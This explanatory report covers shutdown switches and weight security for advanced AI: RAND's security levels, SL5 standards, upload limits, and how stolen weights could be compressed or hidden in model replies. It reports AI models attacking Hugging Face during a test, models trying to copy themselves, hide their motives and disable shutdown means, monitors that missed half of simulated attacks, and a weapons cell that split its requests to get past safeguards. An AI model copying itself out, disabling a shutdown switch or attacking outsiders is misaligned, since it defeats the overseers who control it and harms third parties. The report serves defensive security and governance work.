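# Shutdown switches and stronger security as safeguards against hostile use of advanced AI

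## What a shutdown switch can reach, and how AI gets into hostile hands

A shutdown switch is any technical means of stopping or disconnecting an AI system in an emergency. Legislators, researchers and AI companies have proposed such switches to guard against the theft and abuse of advanced AI. They usually discuss the switches alongside security strong enough to keep criminals, hostile governments and dishonest insiders away from the models and the machines that run them. How well either safeguard works depends on what an AI model physically is, where it runs and who holds a copy.

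### Weights, training and inference

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) describes these as billions of numbers that together make up the model, so anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run a copy. Developers train a model by running it on vast amounts of text and other data and adjusting the weights little by little until the outputs improve. Running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks is called inference.

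Training a leading AI model takes far more hardware than running it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that training one may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the processors that do most AI computation), while a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development. He concludes that governments could restrict training far more easily than use, because large clusters are hard to hide, unlike small ones.

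The file is also fairly small. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte (a trillion numbers at one byte each), which fits on a portable drive. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 paper by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, compares weights with the know-how behind a model, which a thief might also want. Know-how is scattered through code, documents, conversations and researchers' memories, whereas a company can keep its weights on a few secured servers. This makes weights easier to guard, but it also means that one successful theft yields the whole model and some of the techniques used to build it.

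### Hosted and open-weight models

Most people use advanced AI as a hosted model, which runs on servers that its developer or a contracted cloud company controls. Users send requests over a network and the weights never leave those servers, so the developer can cut off access quickly. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours, as Rozenshtein recounts.

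Anyone may download and run the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer has no comparable service to withdraw. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the risks of such a model spread internationally and irreversibly after release, and users can remove its safeguards fairly easily. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) estimates that open-weight models are only a few months behind hosted ones in ability. A switch on a hosted model may therefore deny an attacker a particular capability only until a downloadable model offers something similar.

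A shutdown switch acts on the machines and accounts used to provide a model as a service. The model's weights are a file, and a copy on someone else's machines runs without the original developer's servers, accounts or consent, so the developer's switch can't stop it.

### Three routes into hostile hands

Theft of the weights is the most complete loss. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarizes a RAND study, co-written by the security company's chief executive, that identified 38 distinct methods of attack and sorted possible thieves by strength, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations. RAND's five security levels for weights follow the same scale. Some attacks don't require breaking in through the network. Barnett mentions side-channel attacks, which recover data from physical traces that a processor gives off as it works, and notes that a developer's own people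 could extract weights from secure hardware much more easily than an outsider could. Weights are more exposed during training, because it spreads many copies across many chips and saves intermediate versions.

To run a stolen model, a thief needs a small computing cluster and electricity. Barnett accepts that authorities might intervene before the model spreads if only a limited group holds the copy, though they would struggle to prove that nobody had copied it again.

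A hosted model can be misused without being stolen. Anthropic has disclosed that a weapons cell based in Yemen used its model Claude to develop guidance, navigation and control software for a precision rocket, and to help with work on ballistic missiles and hypersonic glide systems. The National's *Quest for ‘magic AI kill switch’ after US enemies take weapons systems offline* (2026) reports that the cell concealed its aims and split the work over several sessions to get round safeguards that had blocked some of its requests. The cell eventually test-fired a guided rocket, although Anthropic found no evidence that it had fielded a working weapon.

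Claude's weights stayed with the developer throughout. But the cell had also built a simulation toolkit that runs offline, and closing the cell's accounts would not disable it. David Reis of Alice, a company that sells tools for detecting AI abuse, told The National that platforms and investigators lose track of something once it goes offline. He added that attackers lose little by trying again, which suggests that closing an account may only delay a user who can open another.

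The remaining route is distillation, in which someone sends a hosted model many questions, records the answers and trains another model on them. The second model has its own weights but reproduces part of the first one's ability. The original developer can slow this down by finding and closing the accounts that collect the answers, but its shutdown switch can't turn off the second model once it exists.

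### Loss of control is a different problem

In all three routes, people use an AI system for their own ends. Loss of control, by contrast, means that human oversight fails to constrain the system itself. The *International AI Safety Report* for 2026 classes this hypothesised danger as a malfunction, along with flawed code and misleading medical advice, according to a summary by ASIS, an association of security professionals.

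Public debate often confuses the two, partly because of one incident. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test of their hacking ability. No thief or hostile customer was involved. American lawmakers nevertheless responded with a bill that would require developers to be able to shut down their models at short notice, as Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI ‘kill switch’ bill* reports.

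The same shutdown can be used against both rogue AI and malicious use, which is a practical reason to treat them together. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives two examples of when to shut down a data centre: when it is running a rogue AI, and when a malicious person is using an AI there for a large cyberattack. But the obstacles differ, because a thief moves the model file to hardware of his own choosing and pays to keep it running, while an out-of-control system might interfere with the switch directly. Semafor reports that models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable the means of stopping them.

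### Where a stop can be applied

People can stop an AI system at six places.

| Place | What a stop there does | Who operates it |
|---|---|---|
| User account | Ends access for one user or organisation | The developer's staff close the account; a company that runs its own AI agents can also halt those. |
| Model service | Withdraws a hosted model from all its users | The developer operates it, sometimes on a government's order. |
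| Data centre | Shuts down selected servers or the whole site | The site's operator does this, whether that is the developer or a cloud company. |
| Chip | Stops or slows any processor that lacks a valid permission | Whoever issues the permissions operates it, which could be a manufacturer or a public authority. |
| Network | Cuts a system off from its users and from other machines | The site's engineers disconnect it, or an internet provider blocks the traffic. |
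| Power supply | Turns off everything on the circuit | The site's engineers control the mains intake and the backup supply; the electricity company controls only the grid connection. |

Shutdown switches are most precise at the level of the account. MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, sells a product that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks) or a company's whole account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes both this product and OpenAI's new procedure for pausing its own agents. At OpenAI, an AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to anything dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

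Stopping a data centre is cruder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers unplugging particular chips or servers and cutting primary and backup power to a whole site. The latter also halts any unrelated computing there, which is a reason to house AI chips separately.

Stops on the chip are still mostly a proposal. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that work only with valid authorisation, known as an on-chip licence. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* includes a similar scheme described by Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, in which each chip works only if it receives a message from the authorities every minute. Of the six places for a stop, only the chip could provide one that works on hardware in a thief's own building, and only if the thief's chips have the mechanism.

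How many systems must be shut down, and how far away they are, matters more than how hard a switch is to build. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, told Hall that a local cut-off is probably technically trivial, since "you literally unplug a cable", but that a worldwide one would be almost impossible. He also doubts that companies would use even an easily built switch, because a shutdown would lose them money and customers.

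All of these stops also depend on someone noticing that something is wrong. Anthropic tested the automated monitoring described in its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 against 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials. Axios reports that the monitoring never caught half of the attacks and caught only eight every time. It caught the other twelve in some trials but not in others. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its models breached Hugging Face, but that is the company's own judgement, made in hindsight.

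### Why the two safeguards belong together

Security keeps a model where a shutdown switch can reach it. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis write that shutting down AI systems is relatively straightforward if they are contained in data centres. But Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point points out in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that AI also runs on phones, laptops and private networks, and that "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down".

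A shutdown switch limits the harm when security partly fails. If an intruder is using a stolen login to run a model on the developer's servers, the developer can close the account or suspend the service. If someone is still copying the weights, cutting the network may leave the thief with an incomplete file. Once a full copy has left, the developer's own controls no longer work on it, and it can be stopped only through the chips it runs on or through the network and power supply of a building that somebody else runs and the authorities must first find.

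A developer that could have only one safeguard against thieves should choose security over a shutdown switch. A complete theft destroys most of the switch's value, but a broken switch doesn't weaken the protection around the weights. The switch matters more against customers who misuse a hosted model, because they have legitimate access and the most direct remedy is to revoke it.

A switch also gives attackers a new target. Someone who seized control of it could turn off a model that hospitals, banks or power companies rely on. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned ITPro that the sudden loss of a model could disrupt business operations overnight. He was worried about officials acting too readily, but an attacker using the switch would have the same effect. An attacker might also want to disable the switch to keep a misused system running.

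Guarding against one of these dangers can worsen the other. If a chip stops only when it receives a shutdown command, an attacker can keep it running by blocking the command. Nitzberg's scheme instead stops the chip when messages cease, which lets an attacker shut it down by blocking them. Better engineering can make either attack harder, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cautions that it may be hard to design hardware controls that resist adversaries.

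The objection is more serious for switches that can disable more hardware. It matters little if an engineer must pull a cable by hand. It matters much more if a signal could disable every advanced chip in a country, and such a switch would need protection at least as strict as that of the model weights.

Four questions accordingly apply to any measure of either kind, from a cap on uploads to a licensed chip:

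1. What can it stop: theft, misuse of a hosted model, copying through outputs, or only some of these?
2. Who operates it, and does that person or body have the authority and a reason to act?
3. How fast does it work, counting the time needed to notice the problem and decide?
4. Does it still work after someone has copied the weights?

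## RAND's security levels and how well developers protect model weights

Most discussions of how well developers should protect model weights use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and five co-authors. The scale grades a developer by the strongest attacker it could probably stop from stealing the weights. A high grade does not ensure that customers can't misuse a hosted model.

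Nevo's team interviewed 32 experts, including six government security specialists and fourteen senior staff from leading AI companies. The team sorted attackers into five classes, listed the ways someone could steal weights and asked the experts how feasible each method would be for each class. It then placed most protective measures at the lowest level where the attack they guard against becomes feasible.

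The ratings therefore rest on judgement. A count of publicly known attacks would have been a poor substitute, because many of the national security experts said that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about never became public.

### Who the attackers are and how they get in

RAND classifies attackers' operations, rather than the organisations behind them, by "operational capacity", from OC1 for amateur attacks to OC5 for those of the most capable states. A leading state can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but it devotes the money and attention of an OC5 operation to only a handful of targets. The protection a developer needs therefore depends on both the state's skill and how badly it wants the developer's model.

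The 38 attack routes fall into nine groups. Four cover conventional hacking: exploiting a software flaw, obtaining someone's login, breaking the system that checks logins, and getting around that system, for example through a second copy of the weights with weaker protection. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, including distillation. The other four are eavesdropping and access to isolated networks, physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and the use of people, such as employees who take bribes, give in to extortion or joined the company on a rival's behalf. Physical entry ranges from planting a small device to an armed break-in or a military takeover.

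Nevo's team found that attackers had already used the vast majority of these routes on real systems. Some are also cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

The experts scored each route from 1 to 5 by how likely a single operation using it would be to succeed against an average technology company with basic security. Eight routes scored 1 for the three weaker classes of attacker but higher for states. A company that has planned only for criminals may have no defence against those eight.

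Opinions were similar on conventional hacking and weaker attackers, but differed on side-channel attacks and on states' access to large stocks of zero-days (software flaws unknown to the vendor). The upper end of the scale is therefore less certain than the lower end.

Security teams often measure their defences by what an attack would cost, but RAND warns that this is misleading when the attacker is a state. In its example, someone estimates that a usable flaw in the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop. An intelligence agency that already has such a flaw can reuse it for far less.

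### What each level requires

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Characteristic measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack indiscriminately | Cloud providers' data centres, multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, central management of encryption keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying harder, approval by several people for sensitive operations, two independent layers of security |
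| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, a hardware cap on outgoing data, encryption of the weights while in use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, in-house or extremely reliable suppliers, eight independent layers |

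Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND defines SL5, the highest level, more cautiously than the others. A system at any of the first four levels "can likely thwart" the attackers that level is meant to stop, whereas one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them.

Unlike SL2, SL3 is meant to protect against the developer's own staff. RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. At SL3 the developer has to assume that an attacker already has unexpected access, either as an employee or through an employee's computer, so it reduces the number of people who can reach the weights and the number of ways they can do so.

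At SL4, the developer stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware at the most critical points and builds the protection into specialised hardware. That may mean changing how it sets up its data centres. The developer also needs security staff who have dealt with intelligence agencies.

The experts disagreed sharply about these upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Experts also disagreed about cutting the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which some insisted on and others considered unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

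Strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another. A developer with excellent defences against hackers can still lose its weights to a bribed engineer. This makes it hard to give a company a single grade, and RAND describes its lists as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Deciding whether a developer has "reached SL3" takes judgement, and the developer has good reason to keep much of the evidence secret.

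### How well developers protect their weights

In 2024 RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that the leading companies would need help from the national security community to achieve it. RAND considered encrypting weights during use, a central measure of SL4, promising but not ready for production. Many organisations had already adopted measures from the lower levels.

A year later, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (July 2025), a paper proposing new institutions for governing AI, stated that no company met SL3. If that was right, a criminal syndicate or a disgruntled employee had a realistic chance of stealing a leading model.

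According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, some developers have committed to protecting weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, the attackers that SL3 should stop, while others have made no public commitments on security. The report also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the strongest attackers. A commitment to stop certain attackers is weaker evidence of security than a test in which the attackers failed, so the commitments show only that the better-protected companies are aiming for about SL3.

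According to the same report, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because RAND found that most advanced intruders remain undetected for years, and a state that had stolen a model would have little reason to announce it. By 2024, RAND had also counted at least one leading model that had leaked irreversibly, and arguably two.

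### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company will, on its own, maintain or improve its "ASL-3 protections", its own package of misuse filters and security controls.

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard differs from RAND's SL3, despite the similar name. In May 2025 Anthropic amended its policy so that ASL-3 did not have to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. RAND's SL3 covers insiders without that exception, so ASL-3 as amended demanded less protection against them.

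In October 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding list of substantial planned controls on access to its model weights. No employee would have permanent, high-privilege access. Anyone who needed access would have to give a reason, confirm their identity with a hardware device and get a colleague's approval, and the access would expire. The company would also plant fake weights as bait to expose intruders. RAND's SL3 includes similar measures.

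Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 security for the industry once models cross either of two thresholds. The first is when they can substitute for the scarce specialists needed to develop new, potentially catastrophic chemical or biological weapons. The second is when they can automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields such as weapons development or AI. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to these recommendations on its own.

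For automated research, Anthropic's own plan includes "moonshot R&D for security", meaning ambitious projects to find ways of resisting the best-resourced attackers. It also plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders. Anthropic had launched the moonshot projects by April 2026. They may lead to better protection later, but they don't prevent theft now.

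GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the old policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. Anthropic has retreated from that promise, and now argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protection will set the pace. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed the mention of SL4 and of protection against insiders up to the chief executive, but both are recommendations to the industry, not part of Anthropic's own plans.

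The argument about competitors has some force when applied to theft, because a state that wants a capable model can steal from whichever developer has the weakest security. It is weaker for a developer clearly ahead of the others, because only that developer has the weights the state wants, and better security would protect them whatever its rivals did.

OpenAI ties its safeguards to its Preparedness Framework, a policy that rates how dangerous a model's capabilities are. A model rated Critical for cybersecurity, the level above High, requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists stricter controls for the company's more capable models, including isolated testing environments, restricted network access and stronger protection and encryption of weights. OpenAI doesn't give a RAND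 level for these controls, which makes its protection hard to compare with other developers'.

### What it would take to stop the strongest states

The most detailed plan for SL5 comes from a non-profit task force of engineers and security specialists. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of the requirements. They are meant to protect against an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years on the operation and have a budget of up to $1 billion. A developer would need such protection chiefly when its models were close to doing AI research without human help, because a rival state would then have the strongest reasons to steal them.

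Under the draft, the developer trains its models, experiments with them and uses them internally on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, only small "weight enclaves" hold the weights, and each enclave must stay in a single building. Every program must be tested and cryptographically signed before it runs in an enclave, so staff can't freely write and run code there. Hardware limits how much data can leave, and anything larger has to travel on encrypted physical media.

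This makes SL5 difficult to combine with selling access to a model, so for now it is better suited to models that developers use only internally. The draft allows no publicly accessible systems on the network, and RAND likewise found that developers needed further research before they could serve customers at that level of security. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda published in July 2026, proposes special hardware to protect weights in such settings, but still ranks protection against top-tier attackers among the hardest problems in AI security.

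Fewer people would have access, and none of them could act alone. Thiergart and colleagues divide staff into five tiers. Only the highest tier may enter the secure areas unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Important operations on the weights need approval from two people, including at least one from the highest tier. The developer can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key between the two approvers. An attacker would then have to bribe or blackmail two employees instead of one.

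Requiring two people to approve a shutdown could delay it. Under the American government standard from which the draft takes the two-person rule, organisations should consider this risk where public safety requires an immediate response. A developer might therefore sensibly require two approvals to copy its weights but let one person stop a theft in progress.

Vetting is a weak point because a private company can use only sources it can legally access. The draft has employees complete a questionnaire modelled on the one for American security clearances, and adds interviews for the higher tiers. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether such vetting is enough against a hostile state or whether developers will need government help.

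The building's secure areas should normally have no windows and must have no wireless devices, and shielding must stop radio signals from escaping. The racks that hold the chips need their own shielding, strong enough to cut a signal to a ten-billionth of its power. This guards against side-channel attacks.

The chips must protect the weights even if an attacker controls the host computer. Current products fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on a separate processor for part of their protection, and commercial manufacturers don't design against physical attacks. Developers have to request better features years in advance because manufacturers must build them into the design before production begins.

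Trusted suppliers matter because someone who alters a chip in the factory can bypass every other safeguard. The draft calls for several sources of supply where possible, tests for counterfeits and physical inspection, including by X-ray. Data sent between two sites must pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. An American government programme for trusted chip production could help, but private companies can use it only when they work under government contracts.

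### Turning SL5 into a standard

The task force began work in March 2025 and published its first draft a year later. It wants leading developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on what takes longest, such as secure buildings, new chips and the organisation needed to vet staff.

The taskforce's participants include decision-makers from AI laboratories, data-centre operators and chip suppliers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Thiergart and colleagues thank the security chief of OpenAI, the deputy security chief of Anthropic and a former security chief of Google DeepMind for contributing to their draft, but add that the people named don't necessarily endorse everything in it. Neither participation in the taskforce nor contributions to the draft commit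 the three companies to adopting it.

Nevo wants the American government to take a larger part and, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national programme to reach that level. The argument for this is that governments control security clearances and have experience of intelligence operations that private companies lack. But a developer that relies on a government for protection gives that government more influence over its work and may find the arrangement hard to leave.

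A facility that only runs finished models may be possible sooner. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design that builders could implement today with proven technology. The design uses devices that let data flow in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that the most important components behave as intended. Its drawbacks are limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, where users might accept those limits. It wouldn't suit researchers who change their software every day.

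Even if a developer protected its weights perfectly, spies could still steal the know-how behind its models. In their work on this know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 attack routes and propose a separate five-level scale. They point out that a spy can learn some techniques from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. A cap on outgoing data would not prevent this. A state that failed to steal a model might still learn enough to build its own, though it would have to pay for the training.

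### OpenAI's pause of work on Astra

SL5 planning assumes that developers will know well in advance when they need stronger security, but OpenAI had much less warning in August 2026. After several days of internal tests on its unreleased model Astra, the company concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out a Critical rating for cybersecurity. A model rated Critical can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

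The next day, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter security requirements, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) first reported. OpenAI could act within hours because it was applying its own policy, but it also decided for itself what the requirements were and when a project met them.

OpenAI also paused other work. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that after its models attacked Hugging Face in July, the company stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also halted some training of its latest models for two weeks. By 18 August a significant number of Astra projects were still waiting for staff to move them to more secure systems, and the company's largest planned training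 run of its kind was on hold.

OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research". It reported that ongoing monitoring of its models takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored, though this varies widely between projects.

The large training run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating and said that the company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release. Fortune (2026) reported that the release was delayed by a few weeks.

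Astra is thus a clear case of a leading developer slowing its own work because its security wasn't good enough. It is a less direct test of what protection against thieves would cost, because much of the new security was meant to stop the model from attacking outsiders or acting without permission, and stronger protection of the weights was only one of several measures. The two aims overlap, since an isolated network hinders both thieves and a model trying to escape. But OpenAI's figures don't separate the expense of each aim, and in those few weeks the company came nowhere near building the isolated, shielded facilities that SL5 calls for.

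### Whether strong security slows research too much

Many researchers object that such measures would make their work slow and unpleasant. The experts RAND consulted disagreed most about measures that would seriously harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. A developer whose staff must wait for approvals may lose its best people and fall behind a competitor whose staff can experiment freely.

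Supporters of strong security reply that most researchers only need to run the model, adjust it or study its behaviour, which they can do through software that doesn't give them the weights file. RAND argues that such software greatly reduces the conflict between security and productivity. Thiergart and colleagues apply the same idea on a larger scale. They impose the strictest rules on the weight enclaves and let researchers test new ideas more freely on the rest of the isolated network, where a program can run without full human review.

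They also argue that weak security can hurt a developer's competitive position. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and *AI Security Priorities* warns that a rival state could wipe out years of technological advantage by stealing one. A developer that neglects security to stay ahead may therefore end up funding its rival's progress.

The reply is convincing for everyday research but weaker for the largest training runs. Developers may want to spread such a run over several data centres, which must exchange huge amounts of data during training. SL5 forbids direct network links between weight enclaves, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training may be infeasible under their rules. They suggest synchronising the sites once a day by carrying encrypted storage devices between them, but call the idea speculative. They have asked for other solutions and say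 they may change the requirement if someone shows that long-distance links can be secured against attacks by states.

The task force's timetable partly solves this problem. A developer can start on the buildings, chips and vetting now, while research continues under looser rules, and impose the most restrictive measures only when a model warrants them. OpenAI's experience with Astra supports preparing early, because many of its projects paused while staff moved them to systems that met the new requirements. The risk is that a developer makes the final switch too late, since six months is a long time to leave a model exposed once a hostile state has decided to steal it.

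## Upload limits: slowing the theft of a very large file

A thief who breaks into a developer's servers still has to get the model's weights out, and their size makes that harder. Passwords, emails and source code are small enough that a thief can send them out unnoticed among ordinary traffic. Barnett's figure for the top open models is one terabyte, as much data as 500 million chatbot replies of two kilobytes each. An upload limit caps how much data can leave the network that holds the weights.

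Model weights are largest relative to normal uploads on a network used only for training or research, because most of the data there never needs to leave the network. Servers that answer public requests send out far more data, and a thief can try to hide the weights in it.

### How an upload limit works

Ryan Greenblatt described a detailed version in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). The weights stay in an inner data centre, which sends the model's replies to an outer one that deals with users. Everything that leaves the inner centre passes through a few cables, where several independent devices count the data. Counting data is much simpler than judging whether it is harmless. The cables can also be too slow to carry the whole file quickly, so some protection would remain even if an intruder disabled the counters.

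Anthropic says in *Activating ASL3 protections* (May 2025) that it uses "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the systems that hold its model weights. Security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests a theft. The company expected that the limits would eventually be low enough to make copying the weights undetected very difficult, even for an intruder who had taken over much of its network. The announcement gives no figures, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take.

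Whether an upload limit can prevent a theft or only slow it depends on how much data the model must send to its users. Greenblatt imagined a future model with 100 terabytes of weights that writes a short book for every person on Earth, or about 800 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). If the developer could compress each token to a tenth of a bit, the books would total ten terabytes, and a limit just above that would leave far too little room for the weights. But when Fabien Roger tested this compression on small models, he reached only somewhat below one bit per token, and a tenth of a bit looked unlikely without further measures. At one bit per token, the books would be as large as the weights.

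A popular model of ordinary size is harder to protect. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a one-terabyte model whose servers send out a terabyte a day. Any cap that lets this service run would also let a thief who could use all the traffic take the whole file in a day. Greenblatt gave his scheme about a 25 per cent chance of cheaply forcing thieves to defeat the building's physical security, and about a 60 per cent chance of being a useful defence without such a strong guarantee. He offered these as guesses and said he wasn't a security expert.

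Developers can lower the cap by compressing the replies. If the same weak model runs inside and outside the protected network, the inner servers need to send only what that model would not have predicted. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* to compress chatbot text to about a tenth of its size without losing any of the text.

The researchers also tried a more extreme method, in which the weak model drafts an answer and asks a stronger one ten yes-or-no questions, so that only ten bits have to leave. On problems that only the stronger models had solved, the weak model corrected 23 to 72 per cent of its answers on easier tests and 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones. Much of this improvement came from the weak model rechecking its own work. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of expert questions, it corrected 7.9 per cent with the stronger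 model's help and 6.5 per cent when it answered its own questions. The researchers had also given the stronger model the correct answers, which it wouldn't have in real use. Ordinary compression is therefore the more dependable way to tighten a limit today.

### Estimating how long a theft would take

Three numbers give a rough estimate:

T = S / (c × r)

T is the time the theft takes, S is the size of the file, c is the factor by which the thief compresses it, and r is the rate at which data can leave unnoticed. This rate is usually much lower than the connection's full speed, because the defenders would notice a faster transfer.

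A one-terabyte file (eight trillion bits) would take about 2.2 hours to upload at one gigabit per second, and staff might not learn of the theft until it was over. At one megabit per second, the upload would take about 93 days, or about 5.8 days if the thief first compressed the file by a factor of 16.

The delay helps only if defenders have a fair chance of noticing the theft. If their chance of noticing it is p each day, a theft lasting T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. With a 5 per cent daily chance of detection, a 93-day theft would succeed less than 1 per cent of the time, and a 5.8-day theft about 74 per cent of the time. With a daily chance of only 0.1 per cent, even the 93-day theft would succeed about 91 per cent of the time. Since RAND found that most advanced intruders go undetected for years, a developer shouldn't assume that a slow theft will be caught.

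### How far a thief could compress the weights

Developers often compress weights to a half or a quarter of their size to make a model cheaper to run. A thief can compress them much further, because the stolen copy can be repaired before it is used. To measure how much further, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*) compressed open models, decompressed them and briefly retrained them to repair the damage.

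Their main result is for Qwen2-1.5B, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). They compressed it from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, then retrained the restored model on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01 per cent of the amount used to train the original model. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 56.5 to 54.9 per cent. A model with random weights scored no better than guessing after the same retraining, so the ability must have come from the compressed file. The paper calls this 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is nearer 14.

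The larger Qwen2-7B lost more. Its score fell from 70.5 to 61.2 per cent at 2.26 bits per parameter, and to 48.5 per cent at about 1.5 bits. It had only a twentieth as much retraining, which may explain part of the drop.

Brown and colleagues also suggest that thieves could compress models 100-fold or more. Their evidence is that the weights of Llama-3-70B stayed close to the originals at 0.1 bits per parameter, a 160-fold reduction. But they didn't run full tests of the restored model, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. A cautious developer should plan for 16-fold compression, although no one has shown that a leading model would keep its abilities at that level.

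The type of service matters as well, because images, sound and video give a thief much more data to hide the weights in. Brown and colleagues considered a model about the size of GPT-4, which they put at 1.8 trillion parameters or 3.6 terabytes. In their fastest case, the thief controls 200,000 user accounts and can hide stolen data in a tenth of what those accounts receive. Their assumptions give the following times:

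| What each user receives in a day | Without compression | With 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | About 16 years | About 6 months |
| The same, plus one image | About 118 days | About 3.7 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of voice | About 6 days | About 4.5 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | About 3.7 hours | About 7 minutes |

The 32-fold figure is an extreme assumption, and the estimates ignore the attention that such a large operation might attract. The thief would also have to compress the file on the hacked servers, where defenders might notice. Even so, a limit generous enough for a video service would barely delay the theft of a text model on the same network. The remedy is to generate images, voice and video on separate servers and let only text leave the servers that hold the main model.

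### Defences built into the weights

Brown and colleagues also tested three ways of changing the weights themselves. In the first, they retrained a model so that its weights had fewer patterns a thief could use to compress them. This made the weights only 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress, which would add a few hours to a 5.8-day theft.

Another defence rearranges the weights at regular intervals without changing how the model behaves, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. The researchers found that an attacker could easily undo the rearrangement for a single layer of the model, but that recovering a whole model at once was much harder.

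The researchers considered a hidden watermark the most promising. It records when and where a particular copy of the weights was in use. Computing it for one layer took a tenth of a second. The researchers could still read it without error after further training, but they didn't test it against someone deliberately trying to remove it. A watermark can help a developer prove that a model is stolen and find out which data centre it came from, but it can't stop a theft or disable a stolen copy.

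### Checking replies for hidden data

A thief who can't exceed the upload limit may try to hide pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary replies. An early proposal, in Adam Karvonen's *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (2024), was to have a second language model flag improbable text. But a capable thief can hide data in text that reads naturally.

The 2025 study by Rinberg and colleagues proposes a stricter check. A language model chooses each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the developer records the seed, a separate, trusted server can repeat the calculation and check whether the model should have produced that reply. The match is never perfect, because tiny rounding differences between computers sometimes change a token. In the study's experiments, only about 2 per cent of tokens were uncertain for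 this reason, so a thief could hide little data in the replies.

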